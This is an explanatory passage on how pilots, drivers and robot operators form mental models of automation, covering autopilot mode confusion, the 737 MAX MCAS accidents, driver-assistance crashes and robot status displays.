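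The aborted takeoff is a good example of mode confusion. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is still pushing the throttle levers toward takeoff thrust, so if the pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. The pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle first. Above 64 knots, the levers stay where the pilot puts them. Sixteen pilots left out the disconnection when they described the procedure, and at least ten of them must have been experienced on the aircraft. When the researchers asked about it directly, three of the sixteen realized that they had missed a step. Four pilots answered correctly, but one of them did so because they believed it was standard procedure and didn't know what would happen otherwise.

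A pilot might need to leave approach mode if air traffic control ordered a sudden turn to avoid another aircraft. Seven pilots knew no way to do it. Another seven named at least one method that would work and at least one that wouldn't, such as pressing the approach button again.

The researchers also switched off the radio signal that guides the aircraft to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display, where the only sign was that some symbols had disappeared. Just over half the pilots knew what the aircraft would do next, and only 15% knew what it would have done if the signal had failed below 1,500 feet.

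Experience did help pilots avoid some errors. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once and forgot to switch on a mode that would fly to it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience did not reliably reveal gaps in knowledge. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots could get through ordinary flights with a few familiar modes, so they had little reason to learn about the others. Similarly, the hospital staff grew more confident about robot features they had had no chance to learn about.

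These figures don't show how often pilots make such mistakes in service, because the flight was full of known trouble spots, the pilots were volunteers, and several of the measures were answers to hypothetical questions. Some pilots later argued that they would have held the throttle levers back by hand. The automation is also much harder to understand in some situations than in others. In *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five unexpected events. The share of complete and correct explanations ranged from 19% for one event to 86% for another.

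### "Oops, it didn't arm"

NASA researcher Everett Palmer analyzed an automation surprise that occurred while 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators. Rushby (2002) uses this case in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* to show how a computer can search for such surprises.

The crew, flying an MD-88, had levelled off at 2,100 feet when they received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, the autopilot function that levels the aircraft off at the chosen altitude instead of letting it keep climbing. He or she selected vertical speed mode (VERT SPD) at about 2,000 feet per minute and, passing 4,000 feet, pressed the button for airspeed mode (IAS).

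Three seconds later, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode called ALT CAP, which eases the aircraft into level flight. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, which put the autopilot back into vertical speed mode. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at full rate, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet, where a real flight could have met other traffic.

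Capture had in fact armed, but the autopilot disarmed it on entering ALT CAP, because that mode was now levelling off the aircraft. The captain cancelled ALT CAP by turning the wheel, which left nothing to stop the climb. The only warning was that the word ALT disappeared from one window of a display.

Rushby described the autopilot and a pilot's plausible mental model of it as two state machines. A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the rules for how each event moves it from one to another. *Pilot autopilot interaction* notes that more than 80% of the code in modern automatic flight control systems consists of logical statements, so state machines suit these systems well.

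The autopilot's state consists of its pitch mode, which is VERT SPD, IAS, ALT CAP or ALT HLD (altitude hold), and whether capture is armed. The pilot has a simpler model, in which the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs and capture determines whether the climb has a limit. In this model, a limit stays set until the aircraft reaches it or the pilot removes it.

| Event | Autopilot | Pilot's model |
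|---|---|---|
| Pilot presses the capture button | Capture arms, or disarms if already armed | The climb gains a limit, or loses it |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD or IAS | Pitch mode changes to the one selected | The limit stays as it was |
| Aircraft gets near the chosen altitude | If capture is armed, pitch mode becomes ALT CAP and capture disarms | Nothing changes |
| Aircraft reaches the chosen altitude | If capture is armed or pitch mode is ALT CAP, pitch mode becomes ALT HLD and capture disarms | The limit has done its job |

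The two machines don't need to match in every detail. They only need to agree about whether the aircraft will level off. The autopilot will level off if capture is armed or if the pitch mode is ALT CAP. If L means "the pilot's model has a limit", A means "capture is armed" and P is the pitch mode, the condition for agreement is

L = (A or P = ALT CAP)

This condition has to hold after every event. Running the two machines side by side gives the following sequence.

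| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the autopilot level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | No | Yes |

Their predictions differ in the last row. In the row above, the pilot's model leaves out a mode change but still correctly predicts that the aircraft will level off. On most flights the pilot touches nothing during those few seconds and the aircraft levels off as predicted, so a pilot could make thousands of climbs without learning that the model is wrong.

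Rushby used a program called Murφ, which tries every possible order of events until one breaks the condition or there are no new states left to check. It found this sequence in 0.24 seconds on a desktop computer of the time.

The program can also test repairs. Palmer and the engineer Nancy Leveson had examined the autopilot's logic by hand and suggested leaving capture armed until the aircraft switched to altitude hold. When Rushby added this change to the model, Murφ found a new disagreement. If the pilot selected altitude hold partway through the climb, the repaired autopilot would disarm capture, but the pilot would still expect a limit after resuming the climb.

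Rushby changed the design so that altitude hold only suspended capture. Murφ then found that pressing the capture button during ALT CAP would disarm capture without stopping the aircraft from levelling off. Rushby made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and Murφ found no disagreement in any of the seven reachable states. However, this last change blocked the button press in both machines, so the check assumed that pilots knew the button would do nothing, and a pilot who didn't know this could still be surprised.

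### What the formal check can and cannot reveal

A model checker covers every sequence of events in a simplified description, including sequences too rare to be likely in a simulator trial, which samples only a few pilots and flights. It can do this before anyone has built the system. Rushby suggests using the same method to compare an autopilot with its instruction manual, or to find where pilots' knowledge of one aircraft would mislead them on another. If even the smallest mental model that lets pilots predict the autopilot has many states, the autopilot is probably too complicated.

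The check depends on accurate descriptions of the autopilot and of the pilot's mental model. Rushby did not know whether the autopilot model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and nobody had interviewed pilots about the mental model. Its two rules were only a reasonable guess at what a pilot might believe. A disagreement between the machines therefore points to a possible surprise, which researchers still have to confirm with pilots. Finding no disagreement is reassuring only about the mental model tested, since a pilot with a different misconception could still make a mistake.

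The method also omits most of a pilot's thinking. Rushby modeled forgetfulness as an event that randomly flips the pilot's belief about whether capture is armed, and added a light that shows whether it is. With the repaired autopilot, a forgetful pilot who checked the light before every action always predicted the action's effect correctly. But in the model, checking takes no time. The MD-88 captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after the mode change, too soon for anyone to read a display and stop the movement. Changing the autopilot's logic could have prevented that surprise, but a light would not have.

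*Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) addresses part of this limitation by combining the exhaustive search with a simulation that includes time. Pilots' attention and memory are harder to model. Mauro's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* attributes most surprises to either a poor mental model or poor information about what the automation is doing, and argues that these need different remedies. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents involved both causes.

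### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX is a version of the older 737 with larger engines. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in investigating both fatal crashes. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing found during development that the new engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and if it gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift.

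Boeing's solution included software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the same surface with electric thumb switches or a hand-operated wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

As Boeing first delivered it, MCAS worked in the following steps.

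1. It became active when the pilots were flying without the autopilot, the flaps were fully up and the angle of attack exceeded a threshold. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two sensors was enough, even if the other sensor disagreed.
2. It moved the stabilizer to push the nose down, for about 10 seconds in the accidents.
3. If the angle of attack then fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back.
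4. If a pilot used the thumb switches, it stopped. If the angle still appeared too high five seconds after the pilot finished, it moved the stabilizer again.

The sequence ends when pushing the nose down lowers the measured angle of attack. With the sensor stuck at a high reading, no movement of the aircraft could meet that condition. Each time the pilots corrected the trim, they also started the five-second count to the next activation.

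MCAS also changed what happened when a pilot pulled back on the control column. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, describes this change in a formal model. The 737 has a switch under the cockpit floor that cuts off electric trim if the pilot moves the column in the opposite direction. If a faulty autopilot trims the nose down, for example, pulling back stops the trim. But MCAS was meant to operate while pilots were pulling back, so Boeing disabled the floor switch whenever MCAS was active.

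The same pull on the column could therefore stop the trim or have no effect on it, depending on which system was moving the stabilizer. The cockpit didn't show which system that was, so a pilot couldn't always predict the result, though an engineer with the full design could. Comparing the two models reveals this mode confusion, which is built into the design. However, Barshi and colleagues did their analysis after the accidents, when they knew where to look. A designer who modelled MCAS only with working sensors could have missed the danger.

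### What pilots knew, and what Boeing assumed they would do

The crew of Lion Air flight 610, the first 737 MAX to crash, did not know that MCAS existed, according to Barshi and colleagues. Boeing had not described it in the manual that flight crews used. In November 2018, after the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered an addition to the flight manual. The addition described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading, including repeated nose-down trim, and told pilots to use the existing procedure for a "runaway stabilizer". The crew of the second aircraft to crash, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, had supposedly learned about MCAS and received refresher training on the procedure.

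To stop runaway trim, pilots hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle if they are on, move two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and trim with the hand wheel. This procedure works whatever caused the runaway, so in principle pilots need only a functional model of the trim system.

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would recognize unwanted trim from the movement of the trim wheel, the aircraft's path or the force on the column. It also assumed that they would correct it immediately and, if it continued, treat it as a runaway stabilizer. On this basis, Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and Boeing used them for its other aircraft too.

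Boeing had also tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator. The stabilizer moved as MCAS would have moved it, the trim wheel turned, the column grew heavier and the nose went down. But Boeing did not simulate the false sensor reading that would cause this movement, so the pilots got none of the several other warnings that such a reading sets off at the same time.

The Lion Air crew's trouble began at liftoff, before MCAS was active. The captain's stick shaker, which loudly vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and kept going, though it normally stops after a moment. Other warnings showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings differed, and that there was a pressure difference in the system that gives the controls their feel. A single faulty sensor on the left side caused all these warnings, but none of them identified it.

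A stall warning calls for lowering the nose, but close to the ground there is almost no height to lose. The captain called for the memorized actions for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not respond and then had trouble finding the checklist. Barshi and colleagues interpret this as a sign of severe stress, which reduces the working memory needed to reason through a problem. Their interpretation is plausible, though it rests on a voice transcript. The crew then raised the flaps, as they would after any takeoff, and unknowingly allowed MCAS to start.

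### Three flights with the same fault

The two crashes can be compared with the flight just before the first one, when a different Lion Air crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The NTSB took its account from the preliminary accident reports.

| Flight | Left sensor compared with right | What the crew did about the trim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20° higher | Corrected it several times, used the cutout switches, then trimmed by hand | Landed |
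| Lion Air 610, October 29, 2018 | About 20° higher | Corrected it more than 20 times with the thumb switches, the last few times only partly | All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 10, 2019 | About 59° higher | Corrected it twice, used the cutout switches, then apparently reconnected the electric trim | All 157 people on board died |

One interpretation is that the accidents resulted from a system pilots were never supposed to notice. Barshi and colleagues say MCAS was meant to make the new aircraft feel and pitch like the older 737. If it had always worked, pilots would have felt that they were flying a familiar aircraft, which is transparency in the "seeing-through" sense.

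Flight 610 supports this interpretation. After correcting the first two MCAS activations, the crew put the flaps partly down again, which disabled MCAS and stopped the unwanted trim for almost two minutes. Barshi and colleagues say the flight could have landed safely if the flaps had stayed down. The crew had found this solution by accident, and nothing they knew about the aircraft connected the flaps to the trim. They raised the flaps again, and the trim movements resumed. To understand what had happened, they needed to know that MCAS worked only with the flaps up.

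The captain kept correcting the trim for about six minutes without mentioning it, and may not have been fully aware of doing so. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who did not correct the trim enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The opposing argument is that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because they already had a procedure for runaway trim. The previous Lion Air flight is the best evidence for this. Its crew faced the same fault, presumably without knowing about MCAS either, and the procedure worked. The captain disconnected the electric trim with the cutout switches, reconnected it, and disconnected it again when the problem returned almost immediately. The crew flew the rest of the way with manual trim.

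But that crew did not respond as Boeing had assumed. They corrected several MCAS activations before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself, and they worked through the airspeed, altitude and runaway stabilizer checklists. Boeing expected pilots to recognize a runaway by its continuous unwanted trim, but MCAS moved the stabilizer for several seconds, stopped when the pilot pressed the thumb switches, and started again five seconds later. A pilot could easily conclude from each correction that the trim was working.

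Flight 302 is harder to reconcile with either interpretation. Its crew had apparently been told about MCAS, and they discussed the cutout switches and used them after the second activation. By then the aircraft was trimmed too far nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder captured two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the trim. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft went into its final dive.

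Knowing about MCAS and knowing the procedure both seem to have helped, but neither was enough. The procedure prevents further electric trim but does not undo the trim that has already built up, so it is much more effective when pilots use it early. They were least likely to use it early when they were also dealing with a stall warning and several other alerts. The safety assessment treated recognizing the problem as easy, but on all three flights pilots recognized it more slowly or less completely than Boeing had assumed.

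### The NTSB's findings and what has changed

In a September 2019 report, published while the accident investigations were still going on, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. The NTSB also identified a problem with FAA guidance, which allowed manufacturers to assume pilots would respond correctly but did not tell them how to account for multiple alerts. A joint study by the FAA and industry had warned in 2002 that the available methods for assessing human error in a design were unsatisfactory.

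The NTSB also compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. French investigators found that the failure messages had not helped that crew diagnose blocked airspeed probes or connect the messages with the right procedure. Modern aircraft systems share data, so one broken sensor can trigger alerts from every system that uses its data. Together, these alerts can make the cause hard to identify, even if each one is accurate.

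The report made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- Three concerned existing aircraft. The FAA should make Boeing reassess the 737 MAX with all the alerts that could accompany a failure, require the same of manufacturers of other airliners, and notify regulators abroad. Where pilots might not respond as assumed, manufacturers should change the design, procedures or training.
- Two concerned certification. The FAA should develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about pilots' responses, and then write those methods into its rules.
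- Two concerned displays. The FAA should set standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts occur together, and then require airliners to have them.

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to return to service in November 2020, after grounding it for 20 months. The agency required new software that compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it can't move the stabilizer too far for pilots to hold the nose up with the column. The FAA also required revised procedures and simulator training.

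A month later, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. After a two-year transition, the act barred the FAA from certifying new airliner designs unless their alerting systems help crews decide what to do first. In 2022 Congress exempted two versions of the 737 MAX still awaiting approval. In return, it required the MAX fleet to have an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to shut off a false stall warning.

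The software changes deal with the original fault without requiring pilots to diagnose it. If one sensor fails today, the crew may still face a stick shaker and conflicting instruments, but the stabilizer should stay where they left it. The training and alerting requirements address the more general problem that pilots will sometimes meet a failure neither they nor the designers have seen before.

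## Driver assistance: how drivers form expectations of a partly automated car

A driver can buy a car with partial automation, also called Level 2, and turn it on while driving home from the dealer, whereas airline pilots train on an aircraft type before they fly it with passengers. Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver has set and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, with lane centering, which steers. The driver still has to watch the road and take over when the system encounters a situation it can't handle, which is easier for a driver who knows what those situations are.

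### Where the expectations come from

Some expectations form before the first drive. *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla’s Autopilot?* (Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) cites an American Automobile Association survey in which almost 40% of drivers thought that a partly automated system such as Autopilot or ProPilot Assist could drive the car by itself. The names may well have encouraged this, though the figure doesn't separate their effect from that of advertising or news reports. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) describes a July 2026 survey of more than 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries, two-thirds of whom believed that advertising overstated what these systems can do. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey.

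The manual and the dealer can give a buyer a general idea of the system. The dashboard often adds little, because current displays mostly show whether the system is available and whether it is on, as Manser, Campbell and colleagues note in *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*. Drivers learn the rest on the road, mostly in conditions where the system works.

### Limits that drivers hear about but never meet

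In 2013, the psychologists Matthias Beggiato and Josef Krems published an experiment on how a description of adaptive cruise control combines with experience of using it. They sorted 51 drivers into three matched groups of 17 and gave each group a different description. One was correct, an incomplete one omitted the problems drivers would encounter, and an incorrect one added problems that would never occur. All the drivers then used the same system on the same 56 km of simulated highway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, also reports the results.

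The researchers measured mental models with a questionnaire in which drivers rated 35 statements about the system from "totally disagree" to "totally agree". They also gave drivers a visual task to do throughout each drive. Drivers who expect trouble should pause the task, so the researchers used the rate at which they worked on it as a continuous measure of situation awareness.

| Description | Trust and acceptance over the three drives | Work on the visual task |
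|---|---|---|
| Correct | Rose steadily | Slowed when a limit was likely to matter |
| Incomplete | Fell steadily, with no recovery | Slowed only after drivers had met the problem once |
| Incorrect (extra problems) | Started lower, then rose steadily | Drivers were less wary of the extra problems by the second drive |

With experience, all three groups' mental models moved toward that of the correctly informed group, so driving did correct the misconceptions left by a bad description. But drivers given the incomplete description learned of each problem only when it happened, which is harmless in a simulator but may not be on a highway. They also lost trust in the system, while correctly informed drivers met the same problems and trusted it more each time. A manufacturer that hides a limit to make its product more appealing therefore gains very little, since the extra trust lasts only until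 drivers first encounter that limit.

The extra problems in the incorrect description tended to fade from drivers' mental models. In this simulator that was an improvement, because the problems didn't exist. But after three uneventful drives, a driver can't tell whether a warning was false or described a real problem that is rare.

In a follow-up on real roads, *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues had 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drive the same route ten times in two months. These drivers also tended to forget the limits they didn't encounter, which is harmful because the limits were real. Learning followed a power law, in which going from one session to two makes the same proportional difference as going from five to ten. It levelled off after the fifth session,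 or about 185 km and three and a half hours of driving. Drivers seem to form their idea of the system early, from the roads they happen to use first, and then gradually forget the parts of the manual that don't come up there. Beggiato recommends describing the limits fully at the start and repeating them from time to time on the car's display.

Knowing the system's limits seems to matter when the system reaches one. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Drivers Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* compared drivers who had a strong understanding of adaptive cruise control with drivers who had a weak one. Both groups faced simulated events that the system might not handle, such as a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a lead vehicle off-center in the lane. A later study, *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences*, tested new owners after six months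 with their cars. Their knowledge had improved somewhat, and they fell between the two earlier groups in both knowledge and handling of the events. Within the new group, however, knowledge scores did not predict who handled the events well. The researchers attribute this to the small sample, which is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the link comes from comparisons between groups.

Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues (2015) found similar evidence in *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control*, a study of 26 people. Among those who already used the system, their mental model of it affected how they reacted when it failed, but their trust in it did not.

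### A week with Autopilot

Salehi and colleagues studied what people infer about situations they haven't encountered. Ten Iowa commuters whose own cars had adaptive cruise control drove a Tesla Model S from Monday to Friday. They had two training sessions on operating the car and received the manual. They used Autopilot only on the divided highway between Cedar Rapids and Iowa City. Afterwards, nine of them answered questions of the form "What does the car do if...?"

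Eight of the nine knew not to use the system on icy roads, mostly reasoning that the car couldn't see the lane markings. The ninth thought the car could probably detect ice and turn off the steering by itself. But only two knew that, in city driving, this version of the car would not respond to roundabouts, intersections or red lights. Four believed it could deal with all three, two didn't know, and one thought it could manage roundabouts and red lights but not intersections.

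The reasoning about ice shows how a structural model can be useful. People who knew that the car steers by lane markings could infer a limit they had never seen. The same fact should have made them doubt that the car could cross an unmarked intersection, and one person did make that connection. To predict what the car would do at a red light, they would need to know whether it detects traffic lights, which a highway commute would not reveal.

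Salehi and colleagues studied only nine people, too few to show how common these beliefs are. They also did not interview anyone before the week began, so they can't tell what participants learned from the driving itself. The right answers have also changed, because Tesla now sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which drives on city streets while the driver supervises. Drivers who switch between an older and a newer Tesla, or whose car receives new software, need to know which version they are using.

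### Misunderstanding, inattention and override

In the July survey, 30% of specialists named human misunderstanding or misuse of driver assistance as the leading cause of safety problems. That answer combines several failures with different remedies. Drivers who expect a system to do something it won't do have a faulty mental model. Drivers may also look at a phone, or override the system with the pedals or steering wheel, even when their mental model is correct.

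In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The crash initially looked like a failure of the automation. The driver told police they had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. The NTSB's preliminary findings in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) are that Full Self-Driving was engaged, but the driver had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was going more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone. The pedal data don't show whether the driver pressed the accelerator intentionally, since someone who has passed out can also press a pedal. On these facts, there is no reason to think a better explanation of the software would have prevented the crash.

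Two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford's BlueCruise are harder to classify. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved highways while a camera checks where they are looking. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda stopped in the center lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit two stopped cars at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone, killing their drivers. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered away. In each case, another driver just ahead had swerved around the stopped vehicle.

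The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) attributes two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, partly to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. The San Antonio driver was probably looking at the navigation screen for directions to a charging station. The Philadelphia driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone.

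The investigation also found a limit that few owners could have known about. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle (one the sensors have never detected moving), even if it has detected the vehicle. Ford wanted to avoid sudden, unnecessary braking, because at high speed the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car. Ford did not expect that generation of its automatic emergency braking, a separate system, to react to a stopped vehicle in such conditions either.

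Ordinary driving almost never reveals this. An owner will often have felt the car slow down behind traffic that was moving when the sensors first picked it up, and could naturally conclude that the car brakes for whatever is in front of it. The manual would not have corrected the mistake. It warned about vehicles without tail lights at night but did not mention the 65 mph rule, and it described the emergency system as detecting moving and stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum. Very few of the billion hands-free miles that drivers had covered with BlueCruise by the fall of 2026 (Dnistran, *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*) would have exposed the mistake.

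It is not known whether either driver held that wrong model. The San Antonio driver told Ford they were "definitely paying attention" and later declined, through a lawyer, to speak to the NTSB. Drivers can rely too much on a car because they falsely believe it will brake, or because they have driven it for months without a problem. A driver who believed the car would stop had more reason to look at the navigation screen, so misunderstanding could plausibly have contributed to the inattention. The recorded data can't settle this, because they show where the driver was looking and not what the driver expected.

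The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has opened nearly 50 special investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes involving driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). In September 2026 the agency began investigating openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The BlueCruise crashes also involved stopped vehicles, which suggests that more than one manufacturer's system has trouble with them.

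*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public record. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) covers three more crashes whose records also contain redactions. The Katy case is a reminder that driver assistance isn't necessarily at fault just because it was engaged. Without the redacted details, nobody outside the company and the regulator can say whether those drivers misunderstood the car, stopped watching or overrode it.

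### Would a better display help drivers take over?

A car could show its driver what it senses, for example by outlining each vehicle it has detected, or what it is about to do, such as its planned path and speed. Both are part of the car's "mental state" rather than its physical state.

Suppose a car is approaching a stopped vehicle that it has not detected. If a display shows outlines of what the car senses, the driver has to notice that one is missing, and pilots in Sarter and Woods's simulator sometimes took minutes to notice missing symbols. If the car has detected the vehicle but won't brake for it, as with BlueCruise's cruise control above 65 mph, the outline could falsely reassure the driver. A display of the car's plan would show the driver the fact they need, that the car will continue at 75 mph, but it would help only if they were looking at it and comparing it with the road.

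Drivers may benefit more from hearing why a car is acting than from hearing only what it is doing. *I Drive — You Trust* (Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues, 2019) summarizes a study by Koo and others in which a car told its driver what it was doing (such as "the car is braking"), why (such as "obstacle ahead"), or both. Drivers drove poorly when they heard only what the car was doing. They drove better when they heard the reason, which they also preferred. Hearing both led to the safest driving but made people feel worse about the experience. One explanation is that drivers can already feel the car brake, whereas the reason directs their attention to the road.

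Wiegand and colleagues used eight interviews to compare how experts and lay people think a fully self-driving car works, then designed a screen that added the most useful parts of the expert model to the lay one. The screen could explain a puzzling maneuver using nine elements, including the range of the sensors, the objects the car had recognized, where it expected them to move, and its own route. For the 16 people who tried it, the most important elements were the recognized objects and their predicted movement. Their situation awareness rose significantly after they saw the explanation. But they were making sense of something the car had already done and didn't need to take over, so they had more time than a driver who has to brake.

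Manser and colleagues studied the takeover problem more directly. They tested 48 people in a simulator with two imaginary systems. The Level 3 system drove by itself but could prompt the person to intervene, while the Level 4 system could drive without the person's help. Half the participants had a basic icon that was green whenever the system was on. For the other half, the icon also turned yellow, flashed and beeped when the car was having difficulty, for instance with dirty lane markings or a motorcycle ahead.

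The extra warning made no difference to trust or to the overall accuracy of people's mental models, although it had some advantage in the motorcycle scenario. By contrast, average accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.7% after initial instruction that included a training video. People probably learned little from the yellow icon because it looked the same whatever the difficulty was. With the stronger system, it also appeared when the car was about to continue driving normally.

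On one drive, the weaker system failed in a curve and the car went straight until the person took over. People with the fuller display received a request to take over, but people with the basic one did not. Manser and colleagues left the results of this comparison, the most relevant in the experiment, for a later publication. A warning could get people's hands back on the wheel in time even if it didn't improve their general knowledge of the system. The case for showing reasons is therefore reasonably good for driving in general, but none of these studies directly compares a sensing display with a display of the car's plan during takeovers.

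### Training drivers, watching them and limiting the system

The best argument for explanation and training is that they can change beliefs that monitoring can't. A driver can look straight at a stopped car and still wait for the automation to brake. In Beggiato and Krems's study, correctly informed drivers became more careful before they encountered problems, and learning about the system's real limits did not reduce their trust in it in the long run. A manual could also easily mention a rule like Ford's.

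The argument against relying on training is that drivers forget what they learned, and that training does little for a driver who knows the rules but reads a text message anyway. Camera monitoring doesn't depend on what the driver remembers. The German car industry association VDA published research, including four simulator studies, comparing hands-free systems that monitor the driver's eyes with systems that require hands on the wheel. Drivers looked at the road about as much or more with the hands-free systems.

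Ford's BlueCruise shows how driver monitoring can fail. Its camera system counted drivers as distracted only after they had looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. At 74.7 mph, a car covers about 550 feet in that time. A brief glance at the road reset the five-second count, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. The San Antonio driver received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, but in the last five seconds the system classed the driver as attentive. In Philadelphia, the system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. The NTSB asked Ford to make the system add up short glances away from the road and recognize phones. These are faults in one design, and the VDA research suggests that monitoring is worth fixing.

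Limits on where and how fast the system works can make a driver's existing mental model correct. Hands-free BlueCruise operated at up to 80 mph, but its cruise control could respond to stationary vehicles only below 65 mph. If Ford capped the system at 65 mph, owners who assumed that it would brake for a stopped car would be right more often without learning anything, though not always, because the sensors have to recognize the car first. The NTSB asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that tie maximum speeds to what a system can do, though it did not ask for that particular cap. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise and to limit speeding. Ford responded that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. That is a fair defense of the hardware, but it also means that the system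 can do something its driver has no reason to expect even when it works as designed.

With a cap, drivers would lose a feature they pay for, and some might drive faster without any assistance. A cap also works only for limits that the manufacturer can state in advance and the car can measure, such as speed or road type. For those, limiting the system seems better than expecting millions of owners to remember a rule they may need once in ten years. Training and reminders are more useful for limits the car can't detect, such as a stopped vehicle that its sensors miss. Beggiato's proposed reminders would suit cases in between. For example, when the car passes 65 mph, it could tell the driver that it will no longer brake for stopped traffic.

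## Small robots that show their goals, and what people think a robot has seen

A driver can check the display against the road, but someone supervising a delivery robot from another floor may have only the display, so what it shows matters more.

Suppose a hospital robot has stopped at a doorway. The screen shows zero speed, a position just outside room 12, 80% battery and no fault codes. These readings describe the robot's physical state, but they fit at least three causes. The robot may believe that the door is shut, it may be waiting for someone to come through, or it may have lost track of its location. To tell these apart, the operator needs facts about the robot's "mental state".

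| Cause | What the robot's software holds | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| It believes the door is shut | Door: shut. Plan: enter when it opens. Confident of its location | Check the door. If it is shut, get someone to open it. If it is open, make the robot scan again and report the sensor if the error returns |
| It is waiting for someone | Door: open. Person: in the way. Plan: enter when they have gone | Leave it alone, unless a camera shows that nobody is there |
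| It has lost its location | Confidence in its location: low. No usable plan | Don't tell it to continue. Help it find its location again, or send someone |

In the first case, the robot would move again when the door opens, and in the second, when the person leaves. In the third, waiting may not help.

The operator also needs some independent view of the world, because the robot's beliefs can be false. If the robot reports that a door is shut and a corridor camera shows it open, the operator learns that the robot's sensing is at fault. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) treats such disagreements between user and robot as false beliefs, a term from the psychology of how people understand each other's minds. Errors in position are harder to catch, because the screen often shows the robot's own estimate. A lost robot could be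 outside room 14 while the screen shows room 12.

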